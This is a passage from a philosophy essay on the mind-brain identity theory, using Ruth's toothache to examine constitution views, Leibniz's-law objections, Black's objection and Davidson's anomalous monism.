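### Pains made of brain activity

In 1980 Richard Boyd argued that materialists don't need to identify each mental event with a particular physical event. Buchanan and Grzankowski report in *The Essence of the Mental* that he said the issue is "composition versus correlation", not identity versus correlation. In *The metaphysics of irreducibility* (1991), Pereboom and Kornblith defend non-reductive materialism, the view that everything mental is material although mental kinds are not physical kinds. Tiehen counts them among the philosophers who hold that a particular mental state relates to a physical one as a statue does to its clay.

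A common argument for this view resembles the argument about squeezing. Suppose that two types of brain process, P1 and P2, can each amount to a toothache, and that Ruth's toothache on Tuesday involves a P1 process. On this argument, that same toothache could have involved a P2 process instead, but the P1 process could not have occurred without being a P1 process. So the toothache and the process are distinct, and the process merely constitutes the toothache.

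Pereboom gave a fuller definition in a 2011 book. On this definition, a physical state x constitutes a mental state y at a time if and only if:

- y is made up of x and materially coincides with it, meaning that at some level they have the same parts.
- Necessarily, if x exists at that time, then y does too, and is made up of x and coincides with it.
- Possibly, y exists at that time without being made up of x and coinciding with it.

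So the brain process guarantees the toothache, but the toothache doesn't guarantee that particular brain process.

In *Critical Notice*, Ball says the main attraction of Pereboom's view is that it offers a reply to Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose Ruth puts her hand to her jaw, and process N is enough to cause the movement. If her toothache is something other than N, it seems to contribute nothing to the movement. Defenders of constitution answer that a pain and the process it is made of are too closely related to compete as causes. Alyssa Ney, one of the critics Tiehen cites, argues that no account of the relation can keep the pain both distinct and effective without making it a redundant second cause. Identity avoids the problem more simply, because if the toothache is N, there is only one cause.

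Pereboom also leaves "made up of" largely unexplained. He calls the core of the relation primitive, or not open to further analysis, but thinks we understand it well enough when we say that a diamond is made up of carbon atoms. Melnyk (2014), in *Pereboom's Robust Non-reductive Physicalism*, replies that we understand such cases because we can say more. In a simplified illustration, he says that an isolated water molecule is an oxygen atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms, at an angle of about 104.5 degrees and a distance of just under a ten-billionth of a metre. He writes an equals sign after the "is", so in explaining what the molecule is made of, he states an identity.

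Melnyk argues that nothing comparable follows from the primitive relation. Even if N makes up Ruth's toothache, someone who knew all about N, its physical circumstances and the laws of physics could not work out that N made up any mental state, let alone a toothache. The relation also allows two physically identical processes in identical circumstances to make up different kinds of mental state, such as an ache and an itch, which physicalists have to rule out. Pereboom adds that there are no fundamental laws by which the mental emerges from the physical, but Melnyk points out that mental properties might instead be distributed among physical systems at random, without any law.

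The second condition in Pereboom's definition says that N guarantees the toothache, but Melnyk asks what kind of necessity this is. It can't be the necessity of a thing being itself, because Pereboom denies that the toothache is N. It can't come from a law of emergence either, because Pereboom denies that there are any. Unless the connection follows from the meanings of our words, it must be a new and unexplained kind of necessity between two distinct things. I don't think the identity theorist's account of the guarantee has this gap, because a process can't occur without itself.

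In his own alternative, Melnyk doesn't identify the toothache with N either. He proposes that for a toothache to occur just is for some state or other to play a certain role, and that N plays that role. Physics could then in principle explain why N guarantees a toothache. But this explanation also depends on a "just is" claim, about what it is to have a toothache.

Buchanan and Grzankowski ask defenders of constitution which physical thing the statue is, if it is not the clay. They think "itself" is a poor answer from anyone who holds that everything is physical. Their answer uses Kit Fine's theory of qua-objects ("qua" is Latin for "as"). The clay qua statue-shaped is an object that exists only while the clay exists and has that shape. Similarly, they identify a pain with a neural state qua having whatever physical property makes such a state hurt. This pain is physical and located where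 the neural state is, but it hurts essentially, while the neural state might not have hurt. The proposal implies that a great many objects occupy the same place. It also assumes that neural states can hurt at all, which a dualist may deny.

Tiehen keeps the comparison with statues but holds that constitution is identity. He relies on Lewis's counterpart theory, on which each thing exists in only one possible world. On this theory, "Ruth could have been a dentist" means that some other possible world contains a dentist sufficiently like her, called her counterpart. Which likenesses matter depends on how we think of the thing. A squashed ball of clay in another world resembles Lumpl as a lump but does not resemble Goliath as a statue, so it can be true that the lump could have survived squashing and the statue could not, even if they are one thing.

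The argument about P1 and P2 then fails in the same way. When we say that Ruth's toothache could have involved P2, we mean that some possible P2 process is mentally similar to it. When we say that her P1 process could not have been a P2 process, we mean that no possible P2 process is physically similar enough. Both statements can be true of a single occurrence. (Tiehen takes the occurrence to be a trope, a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of one tomato.)

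Tiehen also says that pains have causal powers that their physical realizers lack, such as the power to cause sleep loss if realized by P2. Since he thinks each pain is identical to its realizer, he has to say that whether a claim about causal powers is true depends on which similarities we have in mind. Baker's bullet example counts against this, because a bullet's power to kill doesn't seem to depend on how we think of it. But an identity theorist can use counterpart theory against the P1 and P2 argument without accepting that pains have causal powers their realizers lack. Tiehen concedes that counterpart theory has drawbacks, and he doesn't answer the objections to it.

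One can also reply without counterpart theory, by denying that Ruth's very toothache could have involved P2. Tiehen notes that David Robb replies this way. Perhaps we are imagining another toothache that feels exactly the same. Buchanan and Grzankowski say something similar about pains that seem able to exist without their neural bases. This seems the better reply, because the claim that a particular ache could have consisted of different activity is much less obvious than the claim that a lump of clay could have had a different shape.

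### Is the brain all that an experience is made of?

Even if constitution is identity, Ruth's experiences might be made of more than brain activity. Naive realists hold that when she sees an orange, the orange is part of her experience and not only its cause. Enactivists hold that experience is something a whole organism does as it moves about and responds to its surroundings, so brain activity is only part of it. On either view, an experience could be entirely physical, but it would not be "a brain process and nothing else".

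The usual reply is that people can have such experiences when the outside object is missing. They dream of oranges, and some hallucinate. Place gives the example of a green after-image, which someone can have with nothing green in front of them. Surgeons can make a patient see flashes of light by stimulating the visual cortex with a weak current. A toothache can continue after a dentist has removed the tooth.

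These cases show that an experience of a certain kind can occur without the object, but not that the object is never part of such an experience. Similarly, the fact that a sculptor can make a Goliath out of bronze doesn't show that a clay Goliath contains no clay. The identity theorist needs a further step. Suppose Ruth sees an orange, and a surgeon later produces exactly the same brain activity in her with no orange present. If the activity is enough the second time to make it look to her as if there is an orange, it was enough the first time too, and the orange added nothing to how things looked.

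No surgeon has done this, and a flash of light is much simpler than the sight of an orange. A naive realist can also say that seeing an orange and hallucinating one would differ in kind even if Ruth couldn't tell them apart, just as a wax orange can look real without being an orange. But the naive realist still has to explain why the hallucination looks as it does, and whatever explains this seems to have been present when Ruth saw the real orange too.

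Enactivists can point out that dreamers and surgical patients have living bodies, so these cases don't show that a brain could have experiences on its own. An identity theorist can accept this. Ruth's heart supplies her brain with blood, but its beating is not part of her toothache. Dreams count against the stronger claim that bodily movement is part of every experience, because someone who dreams of running may be lying almost still. Years of real running may have shaped the dreamer's brain, but that makes the running a cause of the dream rather than part of it, just as years of eating sugar may be a cause of Ruth's toothache.

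Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, say that most advocates of type identity apply it to felt qualities, such as being a pain or a sour taste, and not to properties such as being a visual experience of Cleopatra, which involve something outside the head. This restriction lets them avoid part of the dispute. According to Buchanan and Grzankowski, Colin McGinn accepted that a particular belief that Fido snores is literally spread out over space and time, because it includes the believer's relations to the world as well as a neural state.

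Even the restriction to felt qualities is open to challenge. Gozzano and Hill mention theorists who prefer to attribute the qualities we feel in sensation to the body, and the qualities we perceive to external objects. On that view, the throbbing Ruth feels is a feature of her tooth or jaw, and the orange colour she sees is a feature of the fruit. Her brain activity might then be her awareness of these qualities without itself having them.

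## Properties that experiences seem to have and brain processes to lack

Leibniz's law gives opponents of the identity theory a simple test. A critic can refute the claim that Ruth's toothache is process N by finding one property that only one of them has. With a for the toothache and b for the process, the test is

∃F (Fa ∧ ¬Fb) → a ≠ b

If a has a property F that b lacks, then a and b are different things. Detectives use this principle to clear suspects. If the burglar is left-handed and the butler is not, the butler is not the burglar, however much else they have in common.

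A critic who uses the test has to show that F is a genuine property, that the toothache has it, and that N lacks it. Identity theorists dispute different claims among these three for different properties.

### Orange after-images

After looking at a bright lamp, people often see an after-image, a patch of colour that is not there. Smart describes one that is roundish and blurry-edged, yellowish towards the edge and orange towards the centre. Nothing on the wall in front of him is orange, and a surgeon who looked into his brain would see nothing orange there either. The after-image is orange but no process in his brain is, so by Leibniz's law the after-image is not a brain process.

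Smart accepts this conclusion but says that it doesn't affect his theory. He identifies the experience of having an after-image with a brain process, and that experience is not orange, just as the experience of seeing green wallpaper is not green. He adds that in a sense there are no after-images, only experiences of having them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares after-images to the average plumber. We can say true things about the average plumber, but they are about plumbers in general, and the average plumber is not an actual person.

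Place has a reason for rejecting this object. He thinks belief in it rests on a mistake, which he calls the phenomenological fallacy. People commit the fallacy when they suppose that someone who describes how things look, sound or feel is describing the literal properties of objects on an "internal cinema or television screen". Place finds it in the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who could trace the effects of sunlight from the eye to the electrical disturbance in the cortex, but could not see how science would ever explain the bright disc that the self then "sees" in the sky.

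According to Place, we learn to describe the things around us before we learn to describe our experiences, and we use the same words for both. When we call an after-image green, we mean that we are having the sort of experience we normally have when we look at a green patch of light. "Green" describes the light, which need not be present. Similarly, if a stationary light seems to someone to move, a physiologist can explain this by showing that the brain process is the sort that normally occurs when the person watches a moving light, and that it therefore leads the person to report movement. The physiologist doesn't have to find anything moving inside the person's head.

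Saying that the fruit or the lamp is orange, rather than the after-image, helps only if we can explain colour without mentioning orange sensations. Smart tried to do this by describing how people sort things. On his account, to call something red is roughly to say that a person with normal sight would not easily pick it out of a clump of geranium petals but would pick it out of a clump of lettuce leaves. He later found this account too behaviourist, partly because it could not deal with the possibility that two people sort things the same way but have reversed colour experiences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats colours as objective properties of surfaces, though ones that would not interest creatures with different eyes.

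The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey also denies that anything in the brain is coloured when we have a sensation of colour, but he uses the point against identity theorists. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) says that they are looking for brain events whose physical structure includes phenomenal properties, such as the felt redness of red. He compares them to supporters of the "psychonic theory", described in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1929, which says that every atom of the body has its own consciousness. He considers this theory closely related to integrated information theory, a current theory that identifies an experience with a certain causal structure. Humphrey himself thinks that sensations are ideas the brain uses to represent what is happening at the sense organs and how the subject feels about it. A copy of *Moby Dick* contains nothing white or whale-like, yet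 a reader can interpret the text as a story about a white whale. Similarly, the brain can represent phenomenal redness without anything in it being phenomenally red.

This is not a good objection to Place and Smart, who also deny that the brain process is orange. They could accept most of what Humphrey says about representation and identify the experience with the brain's activity of representing and interpreting. His comparison is a bigger problem for his own view. *Moby Dick* can be about a white whale even if no such whale ever lived, so if the painfulness of Ruth's toothache is like the whale, her brain might represent hurting while nothing hurts. Humphrey says that sensation is not an illusion, because the subject is not misinformed about what is happening. But that only means that Ruth is right about her tooth, and it leaves open whether anything has the painful quality that her brain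 represents.

### Location, speed and shape

After-images don't seem to be anywhere in physical space, whereas brain processes are in the head. Smart replies as he did about colour. Ruth's toothache is harder to deal with, because it does seem to be located in a molar.

The neuroscientist M. R. Bennett and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker take such reports at face value and say that if you cut your foot, the pain is in your foot. According to Cognitive Philosophy's *Book Review*, the philosopher John Searle replied that people who have lost a limb can feel pain in the missing limb. No pain can literally be in a limb that doesn't exist. This shows that a pain can seem to be somewhere it is not, though it doesn't prove that ordinary pains are in the brain.

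An identity theorist can explain why Ruth locates her pain in her molar by adopting David Armstrong's view that bodily sensations are perceptions of states of the body. When she sees the sun, her seeing does not take place in the sky, where the sun is. Similarly, when her tooth aches, her perceiving is a process in her brain, although what she perceives is in the molar. On this view, someone who feels a phantom limb misperceives, as does someone who sees a straight oar as bent in water.

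Leibniz's law also commits identity theorists to some odd claims. Smart accepts that if a sensation is a brain process, and that process is between his ears and is straight or circular (an absurd simplification, he admits), then the sensation is also between his ears and is straight or circular. It is no objection that the sensation doesn't feel that way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a medical school where the professor of anatomy is also the dean. A visitor might know that the professor hiccups in lectures without knowing that the dean does, even though they are the same person.

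Some critics say that these claims are meaningless, not just odd. A movement of molecules can be swift or slow, but it makes no sense to call the experience of seeing something yellow swift or slow. Philosophers call this sort of error a category mistake. Saying that the number seven is asleep is also a category mistake, and so is saying that it is awake.

Smart agrees that we have not yet given a sense to talk of straight or circular experiences. But if experiences are brain processes, we can easily adopt a convention that gives it one, adding to our present rules for talking about experiences without changing them. That seems reasonable, because people often find a new identity claim strange until they get used to it. Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, recalls that in the 1960s philosophers commonly objected to the claim that water is H2O because it sounds odd to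 talk of a glass of H2O. It does sound odd, but the claim is still true.

### Persons and brains

Bennett and Hacker find a different category mistake in neuroscience, where researchers often write that the brain thinks, decides or believes. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that only a person or other animal can do these things. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, define it as ascribing psychological predicates to parts of an animal when those predicates apply only to the behaving animal as a whole. They concede that it is not strictly a fallacy, since it is not an argument, but say that it leads to invalid arguments.

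We learn and apply words such as "pain" through behaviour. Ruth holds her jaw, winces and chews on the other side. Her brain does none of these things, so on this view it makes no sense to say either that her brain is in pain or that it is not.

According to *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the debate that followed, the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that neuroscientists have discovered the brain doing things very like thinking and deciding. If so, extending those words to brains is progress. Dennett sees no sharp line between questions about concepts and questions about facts, so discoveries can help us decide how best to use a word. Bennett and Hacker do see such a line, and in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) they say they are clarifying the concepts scientists use, not offering empirical theories to replace the scientists' own.

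*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. *Do Brains Think?* is more sympathetic. It defends Bennett and Hacker against Searle's charge of behaviourism and suggests that one can identify the category mistake without accepting everything they conclude from it. But it finds a powerful objection in the naturalism of W. V. Quine, who, like Dennett, rejected a strict separation between conceptual and factual questions.

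An identity theorist doesn't need to take sides, because "Ruth's toothache is a process in her brain" does not imply that her brain has a toothache. When Ruth waves to a friend, her wave is a movement of her hand, but it is Ruth, not her hand, who waves to the friend. Similarly, Ruth can be the one in pain even if her pain is a process in her brain, because the theorist identifies the pain with the process, not Ruth with her brain.

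Bennett and Hacker could support their point with Leibniz's law. The toothache is Ruth's, so if N is the toothache, N must be Ruth's too. An identity theorist can accept this, since a process can go on in one part of a person and still be that person's. The objection is stronger if an event consists of a subject's having a property at a time, because an event whose subject is Ruth could not then be an event whose subject is her brain. An identity theorist who accepts this account of events can still make Ruth the subject in both cases, by saying that her being in pain is her having a certain kind of activity in her brain. Nagel's proposal about states of the whole body has a similar advantage.

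### What only Ruth can know

Sensations are often said to be private and brain processes public. Two surgeons can observe the same process in Ruth's brain, but only Ruth can feel her toothache. If she sincerely says that her tooth aches, and she is not misusing a word, it is hard to see how she could be mistaken, whereas a surgeon looking at her brain could be having an illusion.

Smart explains this authority as a rule of language. Until scientists greatly improve the brain-process theory and people widely accept it, we can find out what Smith is experiencing only by asking Smith, so we have adopted the rule that we normally accept what Smith says. This explains why other people defer to Ruth, but not why she is so certain herself.

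Place has a better explanation, which he owed partly to C. B. Martin. People are seldom wrong about their sensations because they claim so little. "I see a bent oar" is false if the oar is straight, but "It looks to me as if there is a bent oar" may still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a sensation and a person's awareness of it are distinct, so one must be able to occur without the other. In that case Ruth's reports are more reliable than the surgeon's but not infallible.

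Even if Ruth could never be wrong about her aches, it would not follow that they are not brain processes. The inference is an example of what philosophers call the masked man fallacy:

| The masked man | The toothache |
|---|---|
| I know who my father is. | Ruth knows that her toothache is going on. |
| I do not know who the masked man is. | Ruth does not know that process N is going on. |
| So the masked man is not my father. | So Ruth's toothache is not process N. |

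The masked man argument is invalid because both its premises can be true when my father is the masked man. Leibniz's law still holds, but it covers only properties that a thing has however we refer to it, such as being six feet tall. Whether I know who someone is depends on how I am thinking of him. Phrases such as "is known to me" and "is believed to be" are therefore opaque, to use Polger's word, and we can't swap names inside them.

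One might try to repair the argument by taking "known to me" to express a genuine property, perhaps "such that I know who he is under some description or other". My father has that property, but so does the masked man, because I know him as my father. The argument is now valid, but its second premise is false. Similarly, either "cannot be doubted by Ruth" depends on how she thinks of the event, or N has the property too.

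Privacy is a slightly different case, because being observable by several people does look like a genuine property. N has this property, but if Ruth's toothache is N, the toothache has it too, and a surgeon who observes N is observing her toothache. The surgeon doesn't feel it and may not know that it is a toothache. Someone who insists that nobody else could observe the toothache in any way is assuming that it is not a brain process, which is what the argument needs to prove.

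Some objections based on Leibniz's law do not commit the masked man fallacy. Whether something is orange, or in a molar, does not depend on what anyone knows, so the objections about colour and location needed different replies. Philosophers also disagree about whether "could exist without pain" is a genuine property or one that depends on how we describe a thing.

### Black's objection

My father can seem to be two people because he has at least two properties, being my father and wearing a mask, and I don't realise that one man has both. This suggests a new problem for identity theorists. If Ruth can think of a single event both as her toothache and as process N, perhaps the event also has two properties, and one of them is the way it feels. Smart thought this objection the subtlest of those he discussed, and was least confident of having answered it. He believed that the philosopher Max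 Black was the first to put it to him.

With some help from Block's more recent version, we can state the objection as follows:

1. "Ruth's toothache is process N" is not true by definition. If it is true, someone has to discover that it is.
2. When we discover that two expressions refer to one thing, each expression picks the thing out by a different property. We pick out Venus by its appearing in the morning and by its appearing in the evening.
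3. Ruth picks out her toothache by how it feels.
4. How it feels is not a physical property, because no physical description follows from Ruth's way of thinking about it.
5. So the event has a non-physical property, even if it is a single event and occurs in her brain.

Philosophers call this halfway position property dualism. Similarly, the medical school's professor of anatomy is its dean, but being professor of anatomy is not the same property as being dean.

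One reply is that the feeling is itself a physical property. Block supposes that a type of feeling, Q, is a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. That would also be a discovery, so by the same reasoning we must pick out Q by some further property, M, which seems to be mental. If we then say that M is a brain property, that is another discovery, and we need another property to explain it. Block compares this to a series of loans, each of which we can repay only by taking out the next.

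Smart answered that reports of experience are topic-neutral. He borrowed the term from Gilbert Ryle, who applied it to words such as "if", "or" and "because". If you overheard only those words, you could not tell whether the speakers were discussing geology or theology. Smart used "topic-neutral" more narrowly, for words that leave open whether a thing is physical. Someone who reports an orange after-image is saying something like "There is something going on which is like what is going on when" I am awake, my eyes are open and there is an orange in front of me in good light. Ruth might similarly be saying that something is going on in her like what goes on when a tooth is inflamed.

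A dualist and a materialist could both accept such a report. If I say that someone is in the room, the person I am reporting may be the doctor, even if I have never heard of doctors. Similarly, Ruth can pick out her toothache without knowing that it is physical and without using a non-physical property. Smart admits that this works only if we can report that two things are alike without being able to say how. That seems possible, since people often notice that two faces are alike before they can say why.

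Polger points out that Smart was not offering to translate talk about sensations into other words. Smart needed the stronger claim that ordinary talk about sensations is already neutral, and his longer sentence only helps to explain that claim. A neutral paraphrase would not show that there are no non-physical orange qualities. If there were, we could still refer to one in neutral words, as the quality that usually occurs when people see oranges.

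Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, objects that the analysis leaves out experience. If "something going on" covers any sort of state, the report could be true when there is no experience. If it covers only experiences, the analysis contains the notion it was supposed to explain. Place's version has this second problem, since he says that we are having "the sort of experience" we have when we look at a green light. Chalmers draws an analogy with the icon on Rolls-Royce cars, which we may identify by its connection with the cars, although being such an icon is not the same as being a car. Similarly, we may identify an experience as the kind that oranges usually cause, but being an experience involves more than being caused by oranges.

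In reply, Smart stresses the word "typically". Ruth's heart pumps blood to her brain when she sees an orange, but it does that at other times too, so it is not what typically goes on when she sees one. This excludes her heartbeat, but not everything that should be excluded. Humphrey describes a patient, DB, who lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he could see nothing on his right side. When a researcher persuaded him to guess, he could give the location and shape of objects there. Something other than his heartbeat was going on in DB that was like what goes on when people see such objects, but he reported no visual experience of them.

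Chalmers seems right about this. Smart could say that DB's state was not like seeing in the relevant respect, but that respect is how seeing feels, which the analysis was supposed to do without. Block makes a similar criticism of neutral descriptions in general. Ruth could describe her pain neutrally as whatever makes her buy aspirin, but that is not how she thinks of it when her tooth is throbbing.

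Identity theorists have other ways to answer Black. Polger thinks Smart conceded too much by accepting a questionable theory of meaning. On this theory, every expression has conditions that "logically" guarantee that it applies, so to show that a brain process is a toothache, we would have to show that it meets the conditions in the meaning of "toothache". Since those conditions don't mention neurons, they seem to involve properties of some other kind. If we reject the theory, as many philosophers now do, the lack of a logical connection between "toothache" and "process N" is a fact about the two expressions, from which we can't infer how many properties the event has.

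Chalmers and Frank Jackson revived a form of the objection in 2001. They argued that if we can't work out from the physical facts alone that a brain process is a certain sensation, then the identity theory is rather like property dualism as far as knowledge is concerned. Polger replies that the two views are alike only in denying a logical connection between sensations and brain processes, and that denying this connection is not a kind of dualism. He is right that the denial doesn't imply a second property. But even without the old theory of meaning, we can ask what property Ruth uses to pick out her toothache, if not a neutral one.

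Block answers that Ruth picks out the feeling by how it feels, and that how it feels is a physical property, even if she has no physical description of it. Someone can pick out a towel as "that very wet thing" without having heard of hydrogen or oxygen, yet being wet is being covered or soaked with H2O, which is a physical property. So it is a mistake to infer that the feeling is not physical from the fact that Ruth has no physical way of thinking about it.

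He also thinks the regress of properties never begins. When Ruth attends to her pain, the feeling Q doesn't need a further property M to present it to her, because it presents itself. A neuroscientist picks out the same property in another way, such as by its effects on instruments. The identity can therefore be a discovery without an additional mental property. This reply depends on an account of phenomenal concepts, the ways of thinking about an experience that we gain by having it.

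A dualist might object that, whatever the feeling's hidden physical nature, what needs explaining is the side of it that Ruth is aware of, which does not seem physical to her. This objection treats the feeling as one aspect of the oscillation, but Block denies that it is an aspect at all. If Q is the oscillation, then by Leibniz's law the oscillation appears to Ruth as pain. A critic who says that no oscillation could appear that way needs an argument that doesn't assume Q and the oscillation are two things.

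## What token identity asserts

Token identity theorists hold that each particular experience is some particular physical event. With E for "is an experience" and P for "is a physical event", the thesis is

∀x [Ex → ∃y (Py ∧ x = y)]

The kind of physical event can differ from one experience to the next. If Ruth's toothache on Tuesday is process N, her toothache on Wednesday could be process O, in which different neurons fire in a different pattern. N and O don't need to have anything in common physically, apart from being physical events.

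Many physicalists retreated from types to tokens because they thought that creatures with very different brains could have the same kind of experience. This left them with a problem about evidence, since they could not rely, as Place and Smart could, on regular correlations between kinds of experience and kinds of brain process. Donald Davidson, in *Mental Events*, quotes Charles Taylor's view that without such regularities there is "no ground for even mooting a general identity". According to *Reply to Louise Antony* (1996), Naomi Scheman made a similar argument, that only the parallels between mind and body that token theorists reject could entitle them to say that a mental event is some particular physical event.

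Davidson replies that Taylor has confused kinds with particulars. Tuesday's toothache happens only once, so it makes no sense to ask what invariably accompanies it. But we still need a reason to think it is a physical event, and Davidson offers one that doesn't depend on correlations.

### Causes and laws

Davidson starts from three principles:

- **Interaction:** at least some mental events have physical causes or physical effects.
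- **Cause and law:** if one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
- **Lawlessness of the mental:** there are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, a strict law states conditions under which an effect will occur without exception. Davidson illustrates the interaction between mental and physical events with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. If someone sank it, that person's perceptions, calculations and decisions caused a bodily movement, which caused the ship to sink.

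The three principles seem inconsistent. If mental events are causes, and strict laws cover all causes, there should be strict laws about mental events. Davidson answers that one event causes another however we describe them, but events fall under a law only when we describe them in the right terms. *Trope Mental Causation* (Zhang, 2021) discusses an earthquake that makes a building collapse and is reported on page 5 of a newspaper. The event reported on page 5 caused the collapse, although no law connects page 5 with collapsing buildings. The relevant laws describe the same event in terms of forces and stresses.

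Suppose now that Ruth's toothache caused her hand to move to her jaw. Davidson's argument goes as follows:

1. The toothache caused the movement, so the two events fall under a strict law when we describe them in the right terms.
2. No strict law contains mental terms, so this law is purely physical.
3. The toothache therefore has a physical description.
4. Any event with a physical description is a physical event, so the toothache is one.

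The same reasoning applies if a physical event causes a mental one. If it is sound, we can know that Ruth's toothache is some physical event without knowing which. Davidson calls his position anomalous monism ("anomalous" here means "not governed by laws") and compares it with three others:

| | Strict laws link the mental and the physical | No strict laws link them |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental events are physical events** | Nomological monism, where Davidson puts materialists | Anomalous monism |
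| **Mental events are not physical events** | Nomological dualism, such as the view that mental and physical events run in parallel | Anomalous dualism, where he puts Descartes's followers |

### Toothaches and strict laws

Interaction is the easiest of the principles to accept. Davidson's proof covers only mental events that have physical causes or effects, and he doesn't try to show that all mental events do. This limit hardly matters for toothaches, because even epiphenomenalists, who think that pains have no physical effects, agree that an inflamed tooth can cause pain.

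Davidson assumes the principle of cause and law without arguing for it. Ruth may know that biting on ice set off her toothache, but she doesn't know any exceptionless law about ice and teeth. Davidson says the rough generalizations people rely on give them reason to believe that a precise law, perhaps in quite different terms, covers the particular case. Zhang distinguishes a generalist view of causation, on which particular causes depend on laws, from a singularist view, on which laws merely generalize about particular cases. A singularist can accept that the ice caused the toothache and see no need for a strict law. Davidson's argument would be damaged less if the basic laws of physics turned out to give only probabilities. He allows for this possibility, and his argument mainly requires the covering law to be physical.

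The lawlessness of the mental is the most doubtful of Davidson's principles when applied to toothaches, because his reasons for it concern beliefs, desires and intentions. Suppose we try to define, without using mental terms, a man's belief that there is life on Mars. We might say that he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English and means to answer the question, which are also mental conditions. Each time we repair the definition, we need another mental condition.

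Davidson thinks this happens because we can attribute a belief to someone only as part of a reasonably consistent pattern of beliefs and desires. As we learn more about the person, we may have to revise the whole pattern. He compares this with measuring length, which would make no sense unless "longer than" were transitive, so that if a is longer than b and b is longer than c, a is longer than c. Rationality has a similar role in our idea of a belief, but physicists do not have to describe neurons as rational. Davidson concludes that no strict law could connect mental and physical terms, because we apply them by such different standards.

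Ruth's toothache, however, is neither rational nor irrational, and it doesn't have to be consistent with her other aches. Davidson wonders whether pains are mental by his own test. Under that test, an event is mental if we can pick it out with a description that makes essential use of a verb such as "believe" or "notice". He finds that this includes too many events. If two distant stars collide just as Jones notices a pencil starting to roll across his desk, we can describe the collision as the one that happened when Jones noticed the pencil, so it counts as a mental event. Any toothache counts as mental by the same method. Davidson is happy to accept this, because including extra events only strengthens the claim that all mental events are physical.

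But including toothaches in this way gives us no reason to think that they are lawless. Davidson also argues that the mental is not a closed system, since too much from outside affects it. This is a good reason to doubt that there are strict laws about mental events alone, because a blow to the jaw can start an ache. It does not count against strict laws that link brain states to aches. A dualist may believe in such laws, which Smart found implausible when he wrote of "nomological danglers". If there are such laws, Ruth's toothache could fall under a strict law as a toothache, and step 2 would fail. So Davidson's argument is weakest for the experiences that Place and Smart set out to explain.

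Step 4 has critics too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Token-Identity and Minimal Materialism*, Antony and Latham object that an event could have a physical description even if one of its parts were the thinking of an immaterial mind. Davidson can reply that the physical description his argument provides also brings the event under a strict law of physics. It is hard to see what an immaterial part would contribute to such an event.

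### What makes two events one

Davidson also assumes that a single event can have both a mental and a physical description. He thinks of events as "unrepeatable, dated individuals", such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, which was also the cause of Pompeii's destruction. On this view, one event can be both a toothache and a certain kind of neural activity, even if those are different properties, just as one person can be both professor of anatomy and dean.

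Jaegwon Kim has a different theory, on which an event is an object's having a property at a time. He writes the event of x's having P at t as [x, P, t]. The entry on events in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his two principles. The event [x, P, t] exists if and only if x has P at t, and

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, u] if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = u

P is the event's constitutive property, but the event can have other properties. In *On the Metaphysics of Mental Causation*, Moore and Campbell (2015) discuss Sally, who weighs 115 kilograms and steps on a scale. Her step may be nervous, but on their account nervousness is not part of what makes it the event it is.

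Kim's theory makes token identity a much stronger claim, because a single token identity would entail type identity. Let T be the property of having a toothache, and let B be the property of having a certain kind of neural activity. Suppose that Ruth's toothache on Tuesday is [Ruth, T, t] and process N is [Ruth, B, u]. (The object has to be the same in both, so we treat N as something that happens to Ruth and not just to her brain.) If the toothache is N, then T = B. Since T and B are general properties, it follows that Ruth also has B when her tooth aches on Wednesday, and so does everyone else who ever has a toothache.

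If T and B are different properties, an event with T as its constitutive property is never the same event as one with B as its constitutive property. Kim therefore argues that if mental properties are not physical, their instances are not physical either. A philosopher who accepts his theory of events can't reject type identity and keep token identity.

If the constitutive property of Tuesday's ache is narrower, such as having an ache that throbs in exactly this way, then token identity implies only that this narrow kind of ache is a kind of neural activity. Wednesday's duller ache could be something else. But Ruth also has the property T on Tuesday, so by Kim's first principle the event [Ruth, T, t] exists too, and we still need to know what it is. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett finds it implausible to multiply events in this way. In *What Events Are*, he points out that if every difference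 in description made a different event, a sparrow that fell once would have suffered many falls, only some of them irregular and only some of them right to the ground. Kim accepts that there are this many events.

Bennett's own view allows token identity without type identity. In *Précis of Events and their Names*, he agrees with Kim that events are instances of properties, but denies that this settles which names refer to the same event. If he is right, "Ruth's toothache" might refer to an instance of some much richer property than T, and "process N" might refer to that same instance. We could not then infer that T is B. So the argument from token identity to type identity must assume that the property we mention in naming an event is the one that constitutes it.

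Cynthia and Graham Macdonald keep token identity in another way, by holding that a single instance can be an instance of two properties. Red and light red are different properties, because something can be red without being light red. But when a tomato is light red, it seems natural to count one instance of colour, not two. The Macdonalds think that Ruth's toothache could similarly be one instance of both a mental and a physical property.

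Moore and Campbell object that one instance would have to be an instance of endlessly many properties. They imagine a woman who buys a dark red shirt. Its colour is also the colour of Mars and ketchup, but she hates the look of ketchup and has never seen Mars. On the Macdonalds' view, the instance of being the colour of Mars and ketchup did as much to cause her purchase as the instance of being dark red. The Macdonalds can accept this because, as they emphasize in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, causation relates events however we describe them, while explanation depends on which of their properties we mention. There was one instance of colour and it caused the purchase, but mentioning ketchup would not help to explain the purchase.

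This answers the objection, but a theorist who defends token identity by comparison with colour can no longer avoid making claims about types. Being light red is a way of being red, so everything that is light red is red. If having B is similarly a way of having a toothache, then everyone who has B has a toothache. This is weaker than type identity, since there may be other ways of having a toothache, but it is still a general claim about types.

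### Universals and tropes

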